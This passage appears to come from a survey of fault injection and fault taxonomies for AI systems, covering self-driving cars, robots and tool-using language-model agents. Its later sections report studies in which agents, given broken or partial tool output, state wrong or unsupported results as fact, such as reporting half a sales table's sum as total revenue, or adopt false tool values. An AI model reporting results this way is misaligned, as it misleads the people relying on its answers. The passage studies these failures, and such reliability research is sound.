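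The team gives three reasons why the cars tolerated faults so well. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief fault has little time to affect the car. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands, which dampens sudden changes. The third reason is that most of the time there is nothing nearby for the car to hit.

Longer faults could be more dangerous, depending on when they occurred. In one run, the team corrupted the throttle command for 30 frames, and the car braked to offset the extra speed. In another run, a fault of the same length left the car too little time to stop.

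To find the dangerous moments, DriveFI calculates a *safety potential*,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance to the nearest obstacle and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop. This is the margin in the invented example, where the fault reduced it from 4 m to −2 m. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

DriveFI predicts the effect of each fault with a Bayesian network, a model of how quantities such as detected objects, throttle and speed depend on one another. The network learned these relationships from simulated drives with and without faults. The team then recorded a normal drive. For each frame, the program set one quantity to a faulty value, such as full throttle, and used the network to calculate the car's most likely speed, heading and position at the next moment. It then calculated the new stopping distance from equations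 of motion. The team ran full simulations only of the faults predicted to be critical.

Each of three driving scenarios in Baidu's system had 2,400 frames, and 41 types of fault could occur in any frame, making 98,400 possible faults per scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, testing all the faults in one scenario would take 615 days. The network selected 561 critical faults from the three scenarios in less than four hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards, mostly accidents involving a pedestrian. The critical faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. In many of these frames, the software first detected a pedestrian or the car began to brake. The search found no critical faults in the scenario with no vehicle ahead.

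The published speed-up of 3,690 times is the ratio of the 615 days to those four hours. The four hours leave out the roughly 54 hours that the team spent simulating the selected faults, but the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. With both corrections, guided search was about 760 times as fast as testing everything.

The comparison with random injection is less direct. The 5,000 random runs seem to include 2,400 that flipped bits in processors running NVIDIA's software, while the guided search corrupted the outputs of modules in Baidu's software. If the 460 confirmed hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 possible faults, random picks from that list would find one in about 640 runs, or one every four days of simulation. At that rate, 5,000 runs should have found about eight, so some of the difference between 460 and zero probably comes from the type of fault and the system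 under test. The team also did not establish how many hazards the network missed.

### Missing vehicles, late information and lost frames

More recently, researchers have injected faults at the point where a car's perception software passes its results to the controls, so they do not need to know whether a dirty lens, a broken chip or a poorly trained network made a vehicle disappear from those results. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a one-way street between five other vehicles, 8,695 times without injected faults and 9,661 times with them.

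| Injected fault | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| The car misses a vehicle | 5.2 |
| The car cannot see part of the street | 4.9 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.5 |
| The car detects a vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Without fault injection, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. At 54 km/h, the top speed in this test, a vehicle travels 4.4 m during a 0.29-second delay and 8.7 m during a 0.58-second delay.

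These ratios probably understate how dangerous a fault is when it occurs. Each fault had a probability between 1% and 50%. For permanent faults, the simulator made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether the fault would be present, so on average only about 18% of those runs contained one.

The car also passed 1.6 m closer to other vehicles in the runs with injection, but this result is hard to interpret. The team's statistics imply almost the same reduction at every probability, including 1%, at which very few of the permanent-fault runs contained a fault. Something other than the faults may have differed in these runs. The number of collisions is a more trustworthy measure because it did vary with the probability.

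The effect of a fault depends as much on the driving task as on the fault itself. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on a real on-board computer connected to a simulated world, an arrangement called *hardware-in-the-loop*. When the camera lost 10% of its frames, the car completed 94% of runs that involved following another vehicle and 89% of those with a sharp turn, but only 55% of those that required overtaking. Bit flips did the most harm in the control stage, which acts directly on the vehicle, and the least in perception.

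FaultGene uses a language model to write such tests. Its versions reproduced the order of the three tasks but not the exact figures (62% for overtaking). Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves take 200 hours.

### EAST and robots that finish the job unsafely

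A robot that handles objects can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this using *digital twins*, which are detailed simulations of physical robots. Their robot has two arms and performs six tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other or opening a microwave. Two trained control programs operate it using camera images, and one of them, RDT, also takes written instructions.

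The team based its safety classes on 107 findings from 15 published papers. A finding counted only if it documented harm or described an unsafe condition that a tester could check regardless of whether the robot finished its task. The 81 findings that passed support six classes of unsafe behaviour:

- collisions and unsafe contact
- failure to grasp or hold an object
- unsafe release or placement
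- confusion about the target or about which object plays which role
- actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- unsafe starting conditions, access or recovery

A seventh class describes the context, for instance that the robot is following a harmful instruction. EAST has eight fault operators.

| Point of injection | Operators |
|---|---|
| Observation | Hide the target in the camera image |
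| Instruction | Leave out the target; swap two roles |
| Scene | Move an object; change its friction |
| Action | Override a command to the gripper |
| Timing | Delay one arm; change the moment of release during a handover |

The team linked an operator to a safety class only if the evidence showed how something a tester can change could lead to an unsafe result that the simulator can detect. Each run's records must also prove that the requested change took place, for example by showing the object's new position or the time of the delayed command. Otherwise the run is invalid. EAST then checks separately whether the robot encountered the intended danger, whether it broke a safety rule and whether it completed the task.

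In the main comparison, 515 of EAST's 600 tests were valid. The robot encountered the intended danger in 392 of them and broke a safety rule in 182. It still completed the task in 82 of those 182 runs, so a score based on task success would have missed 45% of the violations.

In one such run, the team changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place, which broke a rule, and later put it on the plate as in the original task. Any release more than 5 cm off to the side counts as a violation of that rule, so some of the 182 violations may be fairly mild.

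EAST covered more of the possible tests than random selection did, but found fewer failures. In each of five repetitions, it tried all 74 workable combinations of task, control program and operator, and got valid results for 63. Random selection from suitable faults got valid results for 53 to 59, but recorded slightly more violations (197) and more distinct kinds of failure (39, against EAST's 27). EAST fixes its list of tests in advance and, unlike DriveFI, does not target dangerous moments, which may explain why it found no more failures than random selection.

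It is also less clear how many violations the faults caused. In a separate experiment with 200 runs per operator, five of the eight operators each led to 67 or 68 violations, although their faults were as different as a missing word and a changed friction setting. This suggests many of the violations came from the tasks or the control programs. There were no violations in the runs without faults, but EAST counts a run as a safety failure only if the robot has encountered an injected danger, so the zero may follow partly from the definition. All these results come from simulation, and the team still plans to compare them with results from physical robots.

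### What the vehicle safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* (Pintard, Fabre and colleagues, 2013) lists fault injection among the methods the standard recommends, and *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* notes that fault injection applies to several parts of the standard. The strength of the recommendation depends on the risk, which the standard grades from A (lowest) to D (highest). According to a technical guide on the document-sharing site CSDN, ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing individual software units at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D.

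For automated vehicles, the British standards body BSI (2023) defines fault injection to include inserted errors and failures as well as faults, so the definition covers the corrupted module outputs that DriveFI used. It also includes the response of the safety driver, who may have to take over.

ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes a simple fault injection test in its guide *Fault Injection Testing MIL*. A simulated car with adaptive cruise control follows another car at 40 km/h, 40 m behind it. The tester replaces the distance reading with either zero or "not a number", the two values a broken sensor would likely produce, and runs the simulation for five more seconds. The car passes if it does not brake dangerously hard. Unlike many learned components, the cruise control has a written requirement to test against.

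ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and outputs that are not good enough for safe driving. Its official summary does not mention fault injection. The final draft's contents list has sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI, fault models, ways to test an AI component, and virtual and physical testing. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

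## How fault taxonomies were built and how they compare, 2020 to 2026

Testers can inject only the faults that someone has thought of. They can find more in a *fault taxonomy*, a categorized list of fault types that researchers derive from records of real failures. DeepCrime's developers used the 2019 catalogue by Humbatova and colleagues this way. Newer taxonomies cover whole AI systems, including agents. They differ on what usually goes wrong, partly because the researchers collected different records and excluded different material.

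### From bug reports to categories

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, built a taxonomy for agents in five steps:

1. Collect. They chose 40 popular Python projects on GitHub and gathered closed bug reports and accepted code changes.
2. Filter. Keywords and other simple rules left 19,947 items. The language model GPT-4.1 then removed those that did not describe a bug, which left 13,602.
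3. Sample. They drew 385 items at random, in proportion to four types of project.
4. Code. Two researchers read the sample in batches of 25, labelled each item's fault, symptom and cause, and met after every batch to settle disagreements.
5. Merge. They grouped similar labels into 34 fault types, 14 categories and four broad areas.

The researchers call all 13,602 items documented faults, but they examined only 385 in detail, and GPT-4.1 was right about 83% of the items in a hand-labelled test. The sample size comes from the formula

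n = 1.96² × 0.5² / 0.05² ≈ 385,

which keeps the 95% margin of error for any share within five percentage points. That is good enough for the large categories. Memory management, with eight faults or about 2% of the total, could really account for anything from 1 to 4%.

Many teams have two people label the same items independently and then measure how often they agree. Since some agreement happens by chance, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

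κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "tool fault" and "other", and each puts 20 in the first group. They agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which is much less impressive than 84%.

Annotators often agree poorly at first. When two annotators on Shah's team decided which projects counted as agent software, their kappa was 0.32, and it rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences and refined the criteria. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, started at 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote their rules for unclear cases, a second person labelled 150 failures from GitHub without seeing the existing labels, and kappa was 0.65 to 0.71. A high kappa at this stage means that two people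 can apply the same rules, but another team might still have drawn the categories differently. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) denies that there is any hidden true taxonomy to recover.

Taxonomy builders also need rules for merging labels. Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism and separated failures that looked alike but differed in cause, warning signs or repair. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis.

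The largest area in Shah's taxonomy is infrastructure and reliability, with 155 faults, 72 of them in software dependencies and installation. Reasoning and control has 86, context and memory 67, and tools and integration 62. (These four counts add up to 370, not 385, and the published counts of causes and symptoms add up to 361 and 352.) The most common causes, both familiar from ordinary software, were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in external libraries (21.9%).

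The team then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was in practice. The average was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% of the developers thought the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who read a list of plausible faults tend to recognise them, and the team had recruited some of the developers from the same projects. The ratings also didn't follow the counts. Tools and integration, the smallest area, got the highest average (4.04), and infrastructure, the largest, got the lowest (3.93).

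### How the source shapes the result

Li and colleagues sorted 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub into the same 65 types. Failures of external tools and APIs made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but 2.8% of those from papers. Bad planning made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. A tester who chose faults in proportion to the GitHub records would therefore inject far more tool and API failures than planning failures, but would inject more planning failures if they used the records from papers.

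Neither set of shares is a failure rate, and Li and colleagues treat the contrast between them as a difference in what each source makes visible. A failed call leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, whereas a bad plan may just look like a poor answer. The GitHub search terms, which included "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", probably also favoured visible faults.

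Rules for excluding reports can matter just as much. Shah's team removed user mistakes, such as a wrongly set up environment, as noise. Yu, Wang and colleagues kept them in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026). Wrong settings and misused functions caused 25.4% of the 705 failures they studied, which users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub. *L4* (2025) ranks user faults second, after hardware, among the causes of 428 failed training jobs on one large platform. Hardware is almost absent from Shah's taxonomy, probably because few people report a broken chip to a software project.

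### Twenty-one gaps in 2024

The 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues compared the failures researchers had reported with the faults injection tools could produce. It listed 57 kinds of failure in six layers, including 21 that none of the tools it examined could reproduce.

| Layer | Failures that no listed tool could reproduce | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Service (what users see) | Defective code; wrong configuration | 2 of 9 |
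| Model | None | 0 of 10 |
| Framework (libraries such as PyTorch) | Misused library functions; wrong configuration; poor performance; faulty code | 4 of 6 |
| Toolkit (software between framework and chips) | Use of GPU memory after its release; failed release of memory; a missing or wrong version of the toolkit; faults in NCCL, the library through which GPUs communicate; faults in NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs | 5 of 11 |
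| Platform (job scheduling and shared resources) | Wrong configuration; wrong access rights; memory leaks; outdated tools; competition for GPUs; overload | 6 of 11 |
| Infrastructure | Too little memory; a GPU that loses contact with its host computer; faults in the two main types of network, InfiniBand and Ethernet | 4 of 10 |

Configuration errors are missing from three of the six layers. Most tools for AI frameworks changed numbers inside a running model, so they could not inject a wrong setting in a file.

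The survey generously counts a failure as covered if at least one tool can produce something like it. For example, it lists faulty data preparation as covered by DeepMutation and DeepCrime, although DeepCrime can't remove the step that scales a network's inputs. The model layer's perfect score therefore doesn't mean that testers can reproduce the mistakes programmers make there.

Some later work refines the injection of faults that tools could already produce. The survey called for tools made for language models, and Huang and colleagues built one, LLMFI, for their bit-flip experiments. A tester sets the fault's type, location and timing in a configuration file, and the tool works with many models without being rewritten for each. Altenbernd and colleagues injected intermittent faults into GPU matrix-multiplication instructions during training, whereas earlier tools of this kind mostly produced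 single transient faults or permanent ones. They chose fault rates higher than those in real training runs, so their experiments are stress tests.

Other work has partly closed real gaps:

- *Communication between GPUs.* *FailBench* (2026) kills processes in the middle of distributed training. The survey names a process that exits too early as one possible cause of NCCL faults, so this reproduces one route to them but not a broken NVLink or InfiniBand connection. Meta's engineers, with their 1,500 injected hangs, came at the problem from another side.
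- *Defective code.* *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used language models to write faulty code for OpenStack, a system for managing cloud computers. It caused a visible failure in 44 of 79 runs, compared with 21 of 43 for a rule-based tool. OpenStack is not an AI system, but the method could carry over.
- *Configuration.* Kulkarni and colleagues altered a temperature threshold in a server's firmware, and *Compound AI System Reliability* swapped the model behind a document search.

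### 150 production incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* bases its taxonomy on 150 incidents in running systems with at least two AI components. Of these, 97 came from 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. Two researchers coded the incidents and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their labels. The taxonomy has 23 failure modes in five categories: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (28), and integration (24). Orchestration means coordinating the other components.

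In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong results. Such silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new model, but the software that encoded users' questions still used the old one. The average match score between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

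The true share of silent failures may be higher, because a failure that nobody notices doesn't become an incident report. But crashes that an engineer fixes in minutes may never get a documented cause, which would make the true share lower.

The researchers then injected one fault for each of the 23 modes into their six-component test system and measured five safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works | Result |
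|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and supplies a fallback answer | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Checks results between components, for example how well documents match the question | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | 28% of simultaneous requests affected, down from 78% |
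| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense as well as whether its format is right | Caught 81% of well-formed but wrong outputs |
| Typed interfaces | Check the type of all data that crosses a boundary | 92% fewer integration failures |

With three or more safeguards, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes, or by 71%.

These results come from a single test system and compare the safeguards with plain monitoring. The researchers concede that many companies already retry failed requests after increasing delays, a simple measure that might have achieved part of the gain. They also designed the safeguards for the same failure modes they injected, which makes good results more likely. For instance, the quality gate raised an alarm when the average match fell below 0.62, so it would catch a fall to 0.41 but not one to 0.65.

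The time saved is hard to extrapolate to real operation, where the main delay in silent failures was the 4.2 days before anyone noticed. The test system also had no human stage, so it couldn't show what happens when a tired engineer receives an alarm or a reviewer approves a bad answer.

### Where a borderline fault belongs

The stale index shows why a taxonomy needs rules for unclear cases. The effect appeared in the answers and the mismatch appeared in the search, but the fault began when a job changed one model without changing the model paired with it. Under a rule that classifies faults by origin, this is a model fault because the wrong version was in use. It would be a data fault if new documents had made the index stale.

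Tracing causes back has to stop somewhere, since a person wrote every faulty program. A workable place to stop is the first thing that was wrong inside the system under test. A person's action then counts as a human-in-the-loop fault only if that person was using, supervising or giving feedback to the running system. Where the origin is unknown, Li and colleagues fall back on the first visible sign of trouble, and a tester can do the same. Four cases show how the rule works:

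- A flipped bit in a memory chip that changes a model weight is an infrastructure fault. If a bug in the training program had produced the same wrong weight, it would be a model fault, although the answers would be just as bad.
- A worker labels a cat as a dog, and the label goes into the training set. This is a data fault, because the first wrong thing in the system is a stored label. If the label is right but the training program reads the wrong column, the fault is in the model layer. A user who gives a good answer a bad rating commits a human-in-the-loop fault.
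- An airline renames a field in its booking tool from "date" to "departure_date", and an agent goes on sending "date". Each side works as its developers intended, so the fault is at the boundary and belongs to integration. If the agent has the new description and still invents a field, there may be no fault to inject at all, only a model that sometimes makes mistakes. A run without faults would reveal how often.
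- A supervisor approves the deletion of the wrong file. If the screen showed the right file name, this is a human-in-the-loop fault. If the screen showed a different name from the one the agent had chosen, the fault is in integration, and the approval is its effect.

The last distinction comes up in practice. One developer in Shah's survey described workflows that got stuck waiting for human approval because the software had failed to trigger the next step. The fault is in the code, although from outside it appears that a person is slow.

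### The schemes side by side

The table applies these rules to four of the taxonomies. Ordinary bugs in the code that coordinates an agent fit the five layers least well, and the table lists them under integration.

| Layer | Yu and colleagues, 2024 survey | Shah and colleagues | *Compound AI System Reliability* | Yu and colleagues, 2026 user reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or drifting data | Badly stored memories | Poisoned documents; indexes that new data has made stale | Damaged files |
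| Model | Wrong training settings; outdated models | Wrong model settings | Indexes that no longer fit a new model; changed output formats | Unsuitable number formats; wrong settings |
| Infrastructure | Faulty chips, networks and machines | Very little | Outside failures only if the system made them worse | Too little memory; failed links between GPUs |
| Integration | Changed or misused interfaces | Most faults: parsing, tools, libraries | Tool, orchestration and integration failures | Incompatible libraries |
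| Human-in-the-loop | "Misoperation" | None | None | None, apart from set-up mistakes |

The 2024 survey has little on agents that call tools. Shah and colleagues' taxonomy includes almost no hardware faults, and one of their respondents said it lacked a clear category for output that looks right but is logically wrong. *Compound AI System Reliability* leaves out organisational problems, such as too few people on call.

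Human faults are the largest omission. The users in the 2026 reports made their mistakes while setting up a system, and most of those mistakes remain as wrong settings in a file. The 2024 survey lists misoperation on AI platforms and marks it as covered by three tools, but those tools crash machines or generate altered programs and data, which poorly imitates a person typing the wrong command. Li and colleagues include a category for interaction between agents and humans, but it classifies failures by which of the agent's abilities was involved. None of these schemes has a type for a supervisor who approves a bad action or overlooks a warning.

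Comparing taxonomies also takes a good deal of judgement. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 failure modes in teams of agents. By this matching, 33 of 50 sampled failures fit none of MAST's modes. When the researchers inspected the same failures one by one, they counted 39. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures, which gives a kappa of about 0.32 by the formula above.

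*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that several independent taxonomies of agent failures overlap substantially, and treats this as better evidence of validity than any one team's internal consistency. The overlap suggests that tool errors and poor checking are real and common, but it isn't evidence that the taxonomies are complete, because teams that search similar sources can all miss the same faults.

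### Sorting by boundary or by symptom

Sorting faults by origin suits fault injection because the tester always knows the origin. Engineers who face a real failure usually don't, and they have good reasons to sort faults differently.

*Compound AI System Reliability* instead sorts faults by the boundary between components. When the index and the question encoder no longer matched, each still worked properly by itself, so a monitor on either would have found nothing wrong. Calling this a model fault is correct under the origin rule but doesn't tell an engineer where to put a check. Sorting by boundary does, and it also exposes test plans that examine each part in isolation, like the one in which Kulkarni and colleagues found that only 7 of 34 connections were exercised. Boundary sorting works less well for faults inside a single component, such as a flipped bit.

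The other option is to sort failures by symptom, which is all an engineer has at first. In the 2026 user reports, 229 failures came from incompatible software. Of these, 149 were crashes, 67 were wrong outputs, nine were slow responses and four were hangs. A taxonomy of origins puts all 229 in one category, although the people affected would start looking for the cause in different places.

Some symptoms indicate their cause much more reliably than others. In Shah's sample, changes in outside libraries caused 26 of 28 failed installations, while poorly managed internal state, the most common cause of odd agent behaviour, accounted for only half of those cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts the same behaviour in different categories depending on what it affects later in the run.

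For testers, the most useful symptom may be how noticeable a failure is. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the services that run language models, sorts them by layer and by how easily operators can detect them. It concludes that the most dangerous failures are overwhelmingly silent, meaning that the service returns a normal status code but damaged content. A tester who injects only crashes would never exercise the checks meant to catch silent failures.

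Li and colleagues label each failure record with a source of responsibility, a type, a stage of the work and an ability of the agent. In their example, a failed tool call gets a different source label depending on whether the agent invented an argument, the outside service was down, or the service returned a malformed reply that the agent didn't check. The first case needs a repair in the agent, the second in the connection to the service, and the third on both the agent's side and the service's side.

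## Integration faults when an agent's tools fail or return false values, 2025 to 2026

In the taxonomy by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, failures of external tools and APIs made up about a quarter of the failure records from GitHub. Such failures are fairly easy to imitate, because an agent and its tools communicate through short structured messages that a test program can intercept and change. Judging the agent's response is harder, because an agent with a broken tool can try again, switch to another tool, answer from memory, report the problem or make up a result.

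### The tool-call boundary

To book a flight or query a database, a language model writes a request that names a tool and gives the arguments. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. Requests and replies pass between agent and tool at the *tool-call boundary*. Many agents use a common format for these messages, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program that offers tools is called a *server*.

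Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, describe MCP-Injector, a program that sits at this boundary. It behaves like a server towards the agent and like an agent towards the server, so neither needs any changes. Suppose an agent asks for the exchange rate from euros to dollars. The injector handles the call in four stages:

1. Observe. It reads the tool's name and the arguments.
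2. Decide. It chooses a fault, or none, using a list of weighted faults, the state of any fault already under way and a seeded random number.
3. Act. It forwards the call, receives a rate of 1.10 and changes it to 1.15.
4. Record. It logs the fault, so that the researchers know which runs had one.

If the tool changes something, it matters whether the injector forwards the call. The injector can return a fake error without contacting the server, so the action never takes place, or it can forward the call and discard the reply, so the action takes place but the agent receives no confirmation.

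A fixed seed makes the injector's choices repeatable only if the agent makes the same calls. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reduces this problem by tying each fault to the task, the tool, the position of the call and a seed. The benchmark uses the same fault schedule with and without hints for the agent, which makes the effect of the hints easier to isolate.

Tool faults differ in what the agent receives and in how long they last.

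| Fault | What the agent receives | If the fault is transient | If the fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing fault | A late reply or none | Waiting or retrying works | The agent needs a time limit and another route |
| Explicit error | A message such as "access denied" | Retrying works | The agent has to use another tool or report the problem |
| Silent false content | A normal reply with a wrong or missing value | A second call gives a different answer | A second call can repeat the false value, so the agent needs an independent source |

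With an intermittent fault, one successful retry is no proof that the next call will work.

### Early tests with ChaosLLM and ReliabilityBench

Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* (2025), a small early test of this kind, gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as converting €150 to dollars at a rate of 1.1. It ran each combination of model, task and fault three times, for 45 runs per fault. Every fault lasted for the whole run.

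| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Time ran out | Error message as answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tool | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled value | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool that never replies | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Slow tools did no harm because the agent simply waited, and every run still finished within its limit of 60 seconds. The agents coped much better with nonsense than with a value that was only slightly off. (The paper's text gives 26 wrong answers for slightly wrong values, but its table adds up to 24.)

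In all 15 cases where the agent answered correctly with a tool that never replied, it had worked out the answer without calling that tool, so these cases are not evidence of recovery.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, such as finding and booking the cheapest flight. The benchmark checks the final state of the simulated system, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, not the wording of the agent's answer. About 17.5% of tool calls failed at the fault level tested. The success rate fell by 7.5% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10% for one that also writes reflections on its mistakes. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52.

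Gupta also tested the faults separately and concluded that rate limits, where a service refuses requests after receiving too many, did the most harm. The evidence for this ranking is thin because the best and worst results differ by only four runs, with 80 runs per condition. The published percentages correspond to 79 successes with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits.

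### MCP-Injector and its mostly permanent faults

Iannillo and Gupta had both chosen their faults by judgement, but for MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults on reported incidents. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o classified each thread by the kind of failure and its persistence. Most threads described no failure, and 13,824 were labelled clearly enough to enter the fault profile.

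Permanent faults made up 91.3% of this profile, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%. Explicit errors accounted for 71.2% of the faults, wrong or malformed content for 19.1% and timing faults for 9.7%. Two researchers labelled 117 threads and agreed closely, which supports the categories but is weaker evidence that GPT-4o applied them correctly.

The team tested two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. For each combination of model and framework, they ran 25 tasks three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs, or *cells*. A language model graded the results.

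With faults injected, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework. Counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline, because the agents usually finished with a much worse answer.

The average also includes 55 runs that received no fault, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Excluding all 55 increases the drop to 67%. In one of them, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

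The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The larger model did not retain a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with a considerable advantage for either model and do not show that size has no benefit. The two models also had similar scores without faults, 8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs, so the tasks may have been too easy to separate them.

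The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost the least, and those using the benchmark's own planning loop lost about 0.9 points more. However, the planning loop also made many more tool calls and so received more faults. The evidence for a difference between frameworks was borderline (p = 0.048, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

Iannillo and colleagues rightly describe their profile as a stress test. Public bug reports over-represent faults that persist, because people rarely report a timeout that went away by itself. The injector makes the test even harsher by drawing a fault at the first tool call and, if the fault is permanent, applying it to every later call to every tool. In most of these runs, all the tools stayed broken from beginning to end, whereas a bug report presumably often concerns a single function.

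Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent. Retrying cannot help with the others, and often the best response is to report the problem. In a task that needed Google Maps, one agent explained that it could not use the search tool and offered to try something else, but it scored zero on every measure. The average of 3.23 therefore reflects how much an agent can do without reliable tools and is a poor measure of how well it recovers.

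This explains much of the gap between a 60% drop here and a drop of 7.5 to 10% in ReliabilityBench, which decides separately at each call whether to inject a fault. If each call has an independent 17.5% chance of failing, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.175³, or about 0.5%. With a permanent fault on all tools, all three always fail. The benchmarks also use different models, tasks and scores. A real service's losses depend on how often its tools fail and for how long, so neither drop predicts them.

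### Broken tools and incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used a more varied mix of faults. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. Transient faults had a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, and permanent ones never cleared. Four models completed a total of 2,100 runs with faults. The team sorted the results into correct answers, honest failures (including runs with no answer) and "fabrications", in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

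| Fault | Persistence | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Permanent | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Permanent | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | Transient | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | Transient | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | Permanent | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

When the system denied them permission, most agents admitted that they had no answer, which is better than inventing one, but they seldom used the other route to the answer that was available. Partial data led to the opposite problem, an answer given without enough data to support it. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

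"Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent added up the numbers it had, but it stated the total without noticing or mentioning that data was missing. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. For example, some replies already had only one row.

Retrying a failed call did not seem to make agents more likely to fabricate an answer. When a fault was permanent and produced a visible error, agents that retried three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents retried at most once in 91% of runs, presumably because the reply looked like a success.

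Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and choice of model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation has other causes. DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated much less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (5.5% of runs against 19.0%), although the two gave correct answers at similar rates. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters was correct in 33.0% of runs and the one with 8 billion in 18.9%. This is compatible with the result from MCP-Injector, which compared each model with its own performance without faults.

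### False values that look right

An agent has to trust its tools to some extent, because they would be useless if it had to check everything they returned. Accepting a false value is therefore the clearest sign of excessive trust when the agent could have produced the right answer alone. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using three tools: a web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a second language model that summarised documents. They changed only the part of each tool's reply that mattered to the answer. In the arithmetic test, for instance, they might raise a result of 144 by 10%, to 158.4.

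The study measured *adoption*, the share of cases in which the agent used the false value in its final answer. It also measured adoption separately for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption, all questions | Adoption, questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
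| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

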